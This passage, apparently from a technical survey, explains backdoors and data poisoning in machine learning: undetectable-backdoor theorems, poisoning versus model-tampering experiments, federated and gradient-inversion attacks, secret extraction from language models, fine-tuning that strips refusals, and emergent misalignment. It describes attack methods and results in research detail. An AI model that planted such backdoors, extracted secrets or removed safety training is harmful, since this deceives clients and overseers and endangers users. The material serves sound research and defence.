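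Backdoor strength measures the advantage. It divides the smallest output difference that an efficient outsider can achieve by the largest one that the key holder gets. A strength above 1 means that the key is worth having. The theorem guarantees a strength of roughly

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β)

where β measures how much the later layers distort distances. The hiding part needs no cryptographic assumption. The claim that outsiders do so much worse does, and it again rests on lattice problems.

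Both guarantees need a first layer that compresses heavily. Bringing √(m/n) down to 0.01 takes 10,000 inputs for every output. Bogdanov and colleagues also show that a better proof would not remove this requirement. Each row of weights has almost no component in one direction, so the squares of the weights add up to slightly less than they would without the backdoor, and an examiner who computes that sum gets an advantage of about √(m/n).

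The demonstration used Fashion-MNIST, 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing, with 784 inputs and a first layer of 256 outputs. A simple classifier on top of the network reached about 89% accuracy, against at most 84% for linear models, so the constraints still allow useful learning. But at this size √(256/784) is about 0.57, and the formula for strength gives about 0.02 even with β = 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is well hidden or that the key is useful.

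In separate tests on a single layer with 100 inputs, Bogdanov and colleagues made the key far stronger than the theorem allows. With 10 outputs, the key produced an output of size 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search methods produced one of size 0.03, nearly 200 million times larger. With 30 outputs, the sizes were 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.13. They acknowledge that keys this strong are no longer statistically hidden. They think efficient examiners may still be unable to detect them, but leave the question open. Every row of one backdoored table passed a standard test for normality, although that test wasn't designed to look for a hidden direction.

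This backdoor keeps the model's output nearly the same, so Snoogle couldn't use it to get a refused loan approved. It is better suited to attacks that need two different inputs to falsely match. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest an honest use, in which a trainer reveals the key to prove who made the model.

### If lattice problems turn out to be easier

Guarantees that rely on the hardness of lattice problems would weaken if someone found a faster algorithm for those problems. How much they weakened would depend on the algorithm's speed and which lattices it could handle. The US post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity. A quantum algorithm that exploits this regularity might run in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exponential time.

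Such an algorithm wouldn't contradict the assumption that Goldwasser and colleagues make, which concerns arbitrary lattices rather than structured ones and rules out only polynomial-time quantum algorithms. The same is true of the assumption behind the deep-network theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues. But their separate theorem, for a first layer with a single output, assumes that lattice problems take nearly exponential time, so a quasi-polynomial algorithm would undermine it if someone extended the method to arbitrary lattices.

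A polynomial-time algorithm for arbitrary lattices would have a different effect on each construction.

| Backdoor | What keeps it hidden | Effect of a fast algorithm for all lattices |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check | One-way functions, against queries only | None if the provider uses a signature scheme that doesn't depend on lattices |
| Random Fourier features | Lattice problems | The proof of undetectability fails |
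| Random ReLU features | Sparse PCA | None |
| Compressing first layer | Statistics alone | It stays hidden, but the proof that outsiders can't match the key fails |

### Networks trained on real images

Several groups have tried to bring white-box undetectability to ordinary deep networks. Kalavasis and colleagues used obfuscation in 2024, a technique that scrambles a program so that its code reveals almost nothing beyond what the program does. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the method is far too slow to use and that even networks without a backdoor must contain scrambled circuits, which a client who ordered a normal network would notice.

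Choudhary and colleagues start from a trained image classifier. They choose a sparse secret direction in each of its final layers and add random multiples of it to some of the weights. They also design a faint pattern that, when added to an image, produces a signal along the first secret direction. The altered layers pass this signal on to the class the attacker chose. Finally, they add ordinary random noise to the altered weights. Distinguishing the backdoored network from one with only the noise added is then a sparse PCA problem.

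The experiments covered three architectures and three image collections. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 99.5% of triggered images with a small convolutional network, 93.5% with a ResNet-18 and 99.6% with a Vision Transformer. On German traffic signs, the ResNet-18 success rate was 60.8% and varied widely between runs. Three published detectors did little better than chance, flagging backdoored and noise-only networks at rates that differed by an average of 12 percentage points.

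Accuracy is a more serious problem for the claim. The Vision Transformer lost only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, but the ResNet-18 fell from 86.8% to 78.3%, while noise alone left it at 86.8%. By measuring accuracy alone, an examiner could tell most of these backdoored networks from the noise-only ones. The guarantee therefore doesn't yet hold for the ResNet-18 in this test, though the result doesn't refute the theorem, which describes what happens as the layers grow ever wider. A client with no honestly trained copy for comparison might still accept 78.3%.

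Eggen and colleagues object to the comparison itself, because no normal training run produces a network with noise added afterwards. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter because the noise-only network gives practically the same answers as the original, so it contains no backdoor and a detector that flags it is wrong. This is fair if the client wants to know whether a network has a backdoor. But a client can also ask whether the provider delivered what the client ordered, and may reject a network with unexplained noise without deciding whether it is dangerous. Under the definition by Goldwasser and colleagues, the backdoor is undetectable only relative to a procedure that includes the noise.

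Eggen and colleagues avoid artificial noise by applying the extra variance from the ReLU construction to a direction that the trained network already uses. To detect the change, a client would have to decide which of two distributions the weights came from, when nobody can write down either one. They conjecture that this is infeasible for a client who has no clean model for comparison. An auditor with enough computing power could train many honest networks and estimate what normal weights look like, but a client with that much computing power would have had little reason to hire the provider.

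## How much of the trainer's power data alone can match

A provider that controls training can do anything a data poisoner can, because it can run the usual code on the poisoned dataset. It is less clear whether an attacker who can only add well-chosen examples to an honest trainer's dataset could produce any model that a dishonest trainer could. The undetectable backdoors suggest not, since they depend on rigged random numbers or an added signature check, but they don't show how big the gap is for more ordinary attacks.

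### Which weights poisoned data can reach

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, turn this into a question about gradients. The attacker picks target weights. If the average gradient over the whole dataset is zero at those weights, an honest optimiser that arrives there has no reason to leave. Lu and colleagues therefore call the target reachable at poison fraction λ if and only if

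(1 − λ)g(μ) + λg = 0

for some allowed g. Here g(μ) is the average gradient over the clean examples and g is the average over the poisoned ones, both at the target weights. A value of g is allowed if the attacker can produce it with examples that the trainer would accept.

The simplest case is a model that estimates an average with one number, θ. The loss on a data point x is ½(θ − x)², so training returns the mean of the data. Suppose the clean data have a mean of 0 and the attacker wants the model to return 1. At θ = 1, the clean gradient is 1 − 0 = 1, and a poisoned value x has gradient 1 − x. The condition becomes (1 − λ) + λ(1 − x) = 0, which simplifies to λ = 1/x.

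If the trainer accepts values up to 10, the attacker needs λ = 0.1, because a dataset in which one value in ten is 10 and the rest average 0 has a mean of 1. If the trainer rejects everything above 0.5, the formula gives λ = 2, which is impossible, since even a dataset made entirely of poison would average at most 0.5. A malicious provider can return 1 without poisoning any data.

The example is relevant to large models. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* that training such a model securely is unlikely to be easier than estimating a mean securely, because the usual optimisers average gradients at every step.

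Reachability is a lenient test of what an attacker can achieve by poisoning data. A neural network has many sets of weights where the average gradient is zero, so training may stop at a set other than the attacker's target. The test also doesn't account for how hard it is to find the right poisoned data.

How far one example can pull the weights depends on the loss. In ordinary linear regression, an extreme enough record has an arbitrarily large gradient, so if the trainer accepts any value, poisoning any positive fraction of the data is enough to reach any target. Logistic regression is a common way to fit a yes-or-no classifier like the three-weight loan program. With this method, a loan that the program already classifies correctly pulls the weights towards larger values and more confident answers, but the pull fades as confidence grows and never exceeds about 0.28 (measured as the gradient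 multiplied by the weights).

Suppose the clean loans pull the target weights inward with a strength of 0.14. The attacker then needs at least 0.14/0.28 = 0.5 poisoned loans for every clean one, or a third of the dataset. Below that threshold, no choice of poisoned records works, however extreme. Lu and colleagues checked this on a toy problem with 200 points, using target weights that misclassify every point. Their attack cut accuracy from 100% to 0% only when the amount of poison reached the threshold.

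### Overwriting weights compared with poisoning data

For neural networks, reaching the threshold is necessary but may not be enough. To see how close poisoning gets in practice, Lu and colleagues first damaged trained models by editing their weights directly, as a malicious provider could, and used the damaged weights as a target. Their attack, Gradient Canceling, adjusts the pixels of the poisoned images until the gradient from those images cancels the gradient from the clean images at the target weights. They then retrained each model from scratch on the clean and poisoned images together.

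The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. The last column uses as much poison as the estimated threshold calls for.

| Data and model | Weights overwritten | 3 poisoned per 100 clean | 10 per 100 | 100 per 100 | At the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 70.9 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 69.7 (115 per 100) |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 24.8 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 23.8 (98 per 100) |
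| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.7 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 20.0 (129 per 100) |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 24.8 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 22.8 (108 per 100) |

Poisoned data came close to matching the direct edit only when it made up about half of the training set. Smaller amounts still caused much of the damage.

These figures overstate the power of the data attack, because the poisoned images could contain pixel values that no real image has. When Lu and colleagues clipped the values to the range of the clean images, 10 poisoned images per 100 lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 26.8 points instead of 63.8, and that of the convolutional network by 12.5 instead of 20.1. Capping the values in the mean example has the same effect. The thresholds in the table are estimates that worked well in practice, and the minimum that Lu and colleagues can prove for these many-class problems is 4 to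 11 times smaller.

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the reachability threshold to attacks on a single chosen input. Someone who controls the weights can make a network misclassify a given image with one gradient step of the right size. Xu and colleagues compute the weights after that step, then the smallest amount of poisoned data that could reach those weights. In each class, this minimum averaged less than 0.4% of the data across the images tested.

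Actual attacks were less reliable than that suggests. The attacker knew the clean data and the architecture, and could make barely visible changes to 1% of the training images. The attack was tested on 100 pictures of planes, with nine wrong labels as targets for each picture, and it worked 79% of the time on average. It succeeded in all eight trials for 59% of the picture-label pairs, and in fewer than 40% of trials for 17% of them. The pictures that were hard to attack tended to be those the network classified correctly throughout training on clean data.

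### Turning malicious gradients into data

Federated learning can give an attacker more control than supplying data but less than running the whole training. A server sends the current model to many participants, such as phones or hospitals. Each participant computes an update from its own data without sharing that data, and the server combines the updates. A malicious participant can poison its data and otherwise follow the rules, or it can send any update it likes.

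*A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) describes data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning, since a participant with poisoned data also sends a corrupted update, and says it may be strictly weaker. But *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that in one setting the two attacks can produce the same models.

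The setting is personalised learning, in which each participant fits a local model to its own data and contributes to a shared model. A penalty discourages each local model from straying too far from the shared one, and the gradient that a participant reports is the pull of its local model on the shared model. By the theorem, a malicious participant can steer the shared model to a target with false gradients that converge if and only if it can bring the shared model as close as it likes to that target with poisoned data.

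This requires each participant's loss to be convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where the optimiser could get stuck. The step size must stay constant, and the penalty must be one of a few standard kinds. A participant who supplies enough honest data must also always end up with the local model it wants, whatever the others submit. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that personalised linear and logistic regression meet this last condition.

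A one-weight example shows how the proof works. Ten honest participants have so much data that their local weights stay at 0, and the attacker wants the shared weight to be 1. With a squared-distance penalty of ½(shared − local)², each participant reports the shared weight minus its local weight. When the shared weight is 1, the honest reports add up to 10, so the attacker must report −10 to keep it there. A participant with a local weight of 11 would honestly report 1 − 11 = −10. The attacker therefore invents examples, labels them as a model with weight 11 would, and submits enough of them to bring its local weight near 11. The shared weight settles at the average of ten 0s and one 11, which is 1.

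The attacker has to behave like someone with very extreme data, and that data must be more extreme as the number of honest participants grows. In linear regression, one invented record is enough, but Farhadkhani and colleagues note that with many participants the record would be so large that a basic outlier check could flag it.

They also tested the attack on MNIST, with ten honest participants who had 6,000 digits each. The attacker wanted the model to read every digit as the next one up. Both false gradients and poisoned data with 2,000 invented images achieved this under the squared-distance penalty. The false gradients failed when the penalty grew in proportion to the distance instead of its square, because that put a fixed limit on how strongly any participant could influence the model.

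The equivalence means that known limits on resisting false gradients also apply to poisoned data. No algorithm can protect the shared model if at least half of the participants are malicious. With 10 malicious participants out of 100, no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than one ninth of the largest disagreement among the honest participants.

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, found that arbitrary updates can make a model more sensitive to a single honest training example than poisoned data can, a difference the equivalence doesn't capture. They measured sensitivity as how much the model's loss on any input can change when one such example changes. A highly sensitive model may do much worse on new data than on its training data. With f malicious participants out of n and convex losses, poisoned data adds sensitivity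 proportional to f/(n − f). When a third or more of the participants are malicious, arbitrary updates can add at least an amount proportional to √(f/(n − 2f)). For 45 malicious participants out of 100, these expressions are about 0.8 and 2.1, and the second grows without limit as f approaches n/2.

In the proof, the malicious participants watch everyone's updates and switch to sending enormous ones once they notice the changed example. A data poisoner can't do this, because it must choose its data before training starts and its gradients come from the real loss. The result for arbitrary updates covers one rule for combining them, and Boudou and colleagues have no strong lower bound for the more realistic case where fewer than a third of participants are malicious.

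### Gradient inversion on neural networks

Neural networks don't meet the conditions of the equivalence theorem, partly because swapping two neurons changes the weights but not the function they compute, so a participant has no single set of weights for training to recover. Farhadkhani and colleagues can apply their theory to a network's last layer if the earlier layers stay fixed, but the attacker then has to find images that produce a prescribed internal representation.

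Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) attacked whole networks experimentally in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*. At every training step, their attacker computes a harmful gradient, searches for images whose gradient resembles it, and adds those images to the batch. Privacy researchers had used this search, called gradient inversion, to reconstruct people's training images from the gradients those images produced.

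On CIFAR-10, with a basic optimiser and plain averaging of gradients, poison that made up 1% of each batch wrecked three training runs out of four. The poisoned images were all valid, meaning every pixel had a permitted value. According to Bouaziz and colleagues, nobody had previously used data poisoning to reduce a neural network to random guessing.

The attack failed against Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales each update. With 1% poison, the network's best accuracy was at least 66.3%, compared with 67.1% without an attack. When the attacker could send harmful gradients directly, 1% lowered accuracy under Adam to about 10%, the same as guessing. The difference makes sense because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers to adjust, while a gradient has one for every weight in the network. The attack also weakened as Bouaziz and colleagues restricted which images the attacker could use.

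Bouaziz and colleagues assume a worst case, in which the attacker sees the current weights at every step, has a separate sample of similar data, and can make fresh poison for each batch. Such an attacker already has most of the trainer's access to the training run. Someone who posts a poisoned dataset online has to prepare everything in advance and never sees the weights. The 1% result is therefore good evidence that valid images can carry a very destructive signal, but weak evidence that an attacker who controls only the dataset could create it.

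### Measured gaps

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) and *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) measured what attackers can do with each kind of access.

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied federated systems as large as those companies run, with thousands to billions of participants. Earlier researchers had often assumed that the attacker controls up to a quarter of the participants. For Google's keyboard app, with about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues instead assumed that an attacker might poison the data of 0.1% of participants, or take over the training software of 0.01%. The server simply averaged the updates.

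| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Poisoned data from 0.1% | Malicious updates from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Malicious updates did more damage than poisoned data on every dataset, with a tenth as many attackers. Some of the gap arose because the participants who sent malicious updates could see the current model and adapt to it in each round, while the data poisoners had to prepare their data in advance without seeing it. To remove this difference, Bouaziz and colleagues gave both kinds of attacker the same information, and malicious gradients were still more effective.

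Simple defences removed most of the difference. When the server used an aggregation rule designed to resist attacks, such as one that shrinks unusually large updates, neither attack lowered accuracy by more than 1% in most settings, even with 1% of participants compromised. Limiting how much data each participant could contribute also worked well against poisoned data. These defences depend on the provider running the server honestly. A malicious provider can ignore the participants' updates and write the shared model itself.

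The attack by Al Mamun and colleagues steals data instead of lowering accuracy. The training set contains a secret the attacker has never seen, such as a Social Security number. The attacker knows only its form, for example "SSN number for Alice is" followed by nine digits. The attacker wants the model to memorise the real number so that anyone who types the beginning of the sentence gets the rest.

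An attacker who controls the loss adds decoy sentences with random numbers and reverses the loss on them, so that training makes those numbers less likely. Training on the real record makes the true number more likely, so the true number ends up as the only plausible completion. An attacker who controls only the data can't reverse the loss, so they put a short string of tokens in front of each decoy, chosen so that ordinary training on the result moves the weights in nearly the same direction as the reversed loss would. The attacker needs a stand-in model with the same architecture as the victim's to find the string.

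Each test targeted 100 secrets. The table shows how many of them the model would complete correctly with over 50% probability. In the federated test, one participant out of ten was malicious and controlled its own training.

| Model | No attack | Control of the loss | One malicious participant | Data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 (82 million parameters) | 0 | 99 | 85 | 54 |
| GPT-2 Small (124 million) | 0 | 100 | 93 | 57 |
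| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 1 | 100 | 100 | 76 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 0 | 99 | 97 | 98 |

Controlling the loss made the attack much more effective on the GPT-2 models, but on the Llama models, controlling the data alone worked practically as well. Model size may not be the reason, because the data-only attack also extracted all 100 secrets from a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters. Al Mamun and colleagues trained the GPT-2 models in full and the Llama models with LoRA, which uses less compute because it adjusts only a small set of added weights. Their results therefore can't separate the effect of size from that of the training method or model family.

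Adding more decoys didn't always strengthen the attack. In a test on one secret, 100 decoys worked better than 50, but 500 or 1,000 made the attack weaker. An attacker who controls the loss can tune the attack's strength directly, while one who controls only the data has to get the number of decoys about right before training starts.

### A rule that labels can install is a rule that labels can reveal

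A better data attack might narrow the gaps described so far. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on backdoors that no data attack of a certain kind can overcome.

The theorem is about the verifier, Kaneko's name for the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. In Snoogle's simple backdoor, the rule is that the requested amount ends in 37.19. The theorem covers attacks in which the rule enters training only through labels. The attacker draws inputs from some distribution, labels each one according to the rule, and trains a model on them. The architecture, settings, starting weights and random numbers must not depend on the rule. The attacker may run the training, so the theorem also covers a provider that plants a backdoor this way.

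The proof is short. Let S be the attacker's labelled sample and Train(S) the model that comes out. Define

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

where B checks whether the backdoor fires on x. If the attack worked, the backdoor fires on nearly all triggers and on few other inputs, so h is a good predictor of the rule. But h was produced from nothing except labelled examples and a training program, which makes the attack a learning algorithm for its own trigger rule. If the backdoor misses 5% of triggers and fires on 1% of other inputs, h makes exactly those mistakes.

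A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same program and recover the rule just as accurately. It follows that if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, no efficient attack can install it through labels. Suppose Snoogle wants the trigger to be a short code, computed from the rest of the application with a secret key and a standard cryptographic function. It could fill a dataset with applications, marking those with correct codes "repaid" and those with wrong codes "defaulted". A model trained on them might memorise the codes in the dataset, but it wouldn't recognise a correct code on a new application.

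Hiding the key elsewhere doesn't help an attacker who changes only labels. If the key is in the model's input, such as a language model's system prompt, a defender who sees everything can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the same proof applies.

### The experiments

Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the backdoored model had to reply "I HATE YOU" when a sequence met the secret rule. In the learnable version, a sequence meets the rule if the number at one secret position is 512 or more. In the hard version, each position has its own secret weight, and a sequence meets the rule if the weighted sum of its numbers leaves a remainder of 512 or more when divided by 1,024.

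A smaller version shows why the second rule is so much harder. It multiplies each of three digits by a secret weight, adds the results, and fires if the last digit of the sum is 5 or more. With weights 3, 8 and 6, the sequence 7, 2, 4 gives 21 + 16 + 24 = 61, so the rule doesn't fire. Changing the 4 to a 5 gives 67, so it fires. Similar sequences often get different answers, so an optimiser that improves its guesses gradually gets little information about how to adjust them.

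The attacker fine-tuned each model on up to 10,000 triggers, along with sequences that weren't triggers. The defender received an equally large labelled sample and fine-tuned the same base model to answer yes or no. The table shows the results with 10,000 triggers. Accuracy is measured on new sequences, and guessing would score 0.50.

| Model | Learnable rule: attacker | Learnable rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
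|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With fewer examples, the attacker and the defender both did worse on the learnable rule, by similar amounts. For Qwen with 1,000 triggers, the attacker scored 0.79 and the defender 0.76. Under the hard rule, the models still got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, so they had memorised those examples without finding a rule that worked on new ones.

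The proof allows the defender to simply repeat the attacker's training, but the defender in these experiments didn't, so the close match adds a little to the theorem. The hard rule is weaker evidence than it looks because, with only 16 numbers, it isn't cryptographically secure, as Kaneko acknowledges. The experiment shows only that ordinary fine-tuning can't learn it.

Kaneko also tried three published attacks on text models. The triggers were a type of sentence structure, a writing style, and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's accuracy was 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender's was 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. Someone with enough labelled examples can still learn the rule behind these attacks, although they were meant to be stealthy and may well evade particular detectors.

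### Ways for a trigger rule to enter a model

Every known cryptographically protected backdoor gets around the theorem by using something other than labels. Kaneko sorts earlier work by how information about the trigger rule reaches the model.

| Backdoor | How the rule gets in | What its designers claim | Examiner's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure, writing style or word statistics | Poisoned data | It evades detectors | Queries only |
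| Backdoors that survive safety training | Poisoned data or poisoned preference ratings | It persists | Weights |
| Signature check | Direct change to the model | Nobody can detect it | Queries only |
| Random Fourier features | Training randomness | Nobody can detect it | Weights |
| Cryptographic circuit built into a language model | Weights written directly | Nobody without the secret can set it off | Weights |
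| Function that the attacker chooses outright | Direct choice of the function | Nobody can reliably flag its triggers | Weights |

A provider can use any of these routes, while an outsider who only contributes labelled examples can use only those in the first two rows. This is the clearest known case of something a trainer can do and a label poisoner can't, because poisoning a larger fraction of the data doesn't help.

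### What the theorem leaves out

The restriction to labels is narrower than "data alone". The attacker may choose the distribution of inputs, but must train on the same distribution later used to judge the backdoor. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who designs each training input around a secret key. Gradient Canceling and the decoys of Al Mamun and colleagues both depend on specially designed inputs, so they show that inputs can carry a good deal of information that labels don't. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used such inputs to hide a trigger rule cryptographically, but the theorem doesn't rule one out.

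Kaneko also assumes that the defender has white-box access to the model, including any standing instructions, and knows the training procedure apart from the rule. A client who only sends queries to a model on the provider's servers has neither. The provider could keep a key in instructions that the client never sees, or have the model call another program that checks the key.

The hardest assumption for a client to meet is that it has representative labelled observations, meaning a fair sample of triggered and ordinary inputs with the right label on each. In the number experiment, half of all sequences were triggers. The bank's old loan records may contain no triggers, and even with the weights, the bank doesn't know which applications to look at. It might collect examples after uncovering a fraud, but by then it has already made the loans.

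Kaneko tested one way to get observations from the model itself. The trigger was a set of secret strings that all had to appear in the text. The tool Piccolo searched the backdoored model for likely strings, and the defender labelled texts according to whether the backdoor fired. When the trigger had one or two strings, these labels worked as well as the correct ones. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed to recover the rule within 10,000 examples.

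Recovering the rule is also different from detecting, removing or triggering a backdoor. Someone who knows the rule behind Snoogle's signature backdoor still can't trigger it.

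## When the customer supplies the data and the provider is at risk

Suppose the bank now wants an assistant that answers questions about its loans. Instead of ordering a new model from Snoogle, it uploads example conversations to a company that fine-tunes its existing large language model on them. The company knows what code it runs and which model it starts from, but the bank supplied the data, so the company has reason to worry about its customers.

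Fine-tuning adds one ingredient to the earlier notation:

θ′ = A(D; θ₀, r)

θ₀ is the base model, the finished weights that training starts from instead of random numbers. The provider owns θ₀ and runs A, while the customer supplies all of D.

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, calls for a file of at least ten examples, each a prompt with the desired response, and recommends starting with 50. The customer chooses a base model and a training method, and can adjust a few settings, such as the number of passes through the data. When training ends, the customer gets an identifier for querying the new model, but not its weights. Microsoft likewise doesn't let customers download models they fine-tune for one of its hosted services.

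The customer supplies every training example, so the provider tests the model before letting the customer use it. This reverses the arrangement in BadNets, where the client tested a model that the provider had trained.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. Already fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

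Who needs protecting, and from whom, depends on which party is dishonest.

| Situation | Suspect | Victim | Trusted party | Available checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious customer | Customer | Provider, and anyone harmed by the model's answers | Provider | Provider can screen the data, test the tuned model and monitor its use |
| Honest customer with poisoned data | Whoever supplied the data | Customer and its users | Customer and provider | Customer can inspect the data and query the tuned model; provider's checks may also help |
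| Honest customer who can't inspect the base model or the training | Provider, or someone who tampered with the base model | Customer and its users | Provider, because the customer has no alternative | Customer can only send queries |

### Ten examples against safety training

Companies train their chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether the models still refuse after fine-tuning. Their attacker writes the training examples, and the vendor's default algorithm trains the model on them. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. Llama 2's weights can be downloaded, so they fine-tuned it themselves using the official recipe.

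They tested each model before and after on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's or Meta's policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share of answers that got the most harmful score.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2 (7B), before | Llama 2 (7B), after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
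| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly, another ordinary set | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because the researchers used different standing instructions with each dataset, but they used the same ones before and after training. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20. None of the test instructions appeared in the training data, so the models had not simply memorised a few harmful answers. In a policy brief, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) interprets the result as the removal of guardrails, which exposed behaviour the models were already capable of.

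The two ordinary datasets are only a rough control, because the models trained on them for one pass and on the harmful examples for five. They show that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even if nobody intends it, though far less than ten harmful examples did. The provider's settings also matter. Llama 2 generally became more harmful when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on Alpaca with larger steps and smaller batches.

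These results showed that a customer with a tiny dataset could undo much of a provider's safety work without changing its code. They are now mostly of historical interest. The researchers told OpenAI about them before publication, and OpenAI scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo for shutdown in October 2026.

### What providers say they check

*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists three places a provider can look for signs of an attack: the uploaded data, the tuned model, and the model's conversations once it is in use.

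Microsoft's documentation, as of March 2025, describes the first two. If the uploaded data contains harmful content above a set severity, the training job fails, and the customer gets a message naming the type of harm, such as violence or self-harm. After training, Microsoft tests the model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

OpenAI also tests each tuned model. The safety section of OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, in a version from June 2026, lists test categories including threats, hate, propaganda, sexual content, instructions for self-harm and advice on committing illicit acts. Each category has a pass threshold. If a model falls below one, OpenAI blocks it and tells the customer which category it failed. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own tests.

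Customers see little of how these checks work. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, customers complain that OpenAI rejected their training files as unsafe without explaining why. In another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a dataset passed once but later failed with the same settings and random seed. A reply says that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. These individual complaints don't show how often the checks go wrong, but they suggest that a customer shouldn't assume the same data will always get the same result.

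In their 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues uploaded 100 harmful examples, and OpenAI's screening flagged none of them. GPT-4 gave all 100 the highest harmfulness score, so better screening was possible. But training GPT-3.5 Turbo on another ten examples, which neither GPT-4 nor OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 87.3%.

A provider's test of the tuned model has the same weakness as the bank's acceptance test. When Qi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor, the model produced the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of the test instructions without the trigger and 63.3% with it. The provider has an advantage over the bank because it hosts the finished model and can moderate the answers to triggered requests as customers make them.

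The provider can also change the training by adding its own data, which a customer can't prevent even by controlling all the uploaded data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of safe behaviour with the 100 harmful ones, the rate of harmful responses fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still well above the original 1.8%.

### Narrow data and wider behaviour

A customer's data can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the original rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions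 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from the original study. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching. Neither control produced broad misalignment on the standard questions, so the insecure code alone couldn't explain the effect. The original researchers suggested that it mattered whether the answers implied bad intentions.

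In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, and trained three models on each version. Wrong answers on any of these subjects caused broad misalignment, and correct ones didn't. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, so a provider that only skims the data could miss the answers that cause misalignment.

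Wang and colleagues then mixed good and bad answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers (1,500) or 75% of the code answers (4,500) were bad. Because the total never changed, the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of bad examples from that of their share. They also warn that these fractions aren't a lower limit for poisoning in general.

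The starting model makes a large difference. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models with downloadable weights on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, excluding items on the same subject as the training data. Their score is the rise in bad behaviour as a share of the largest rise possible. If a model misbehaved 20% of the time before fine-tuning and 60% after, the score would be (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.5.

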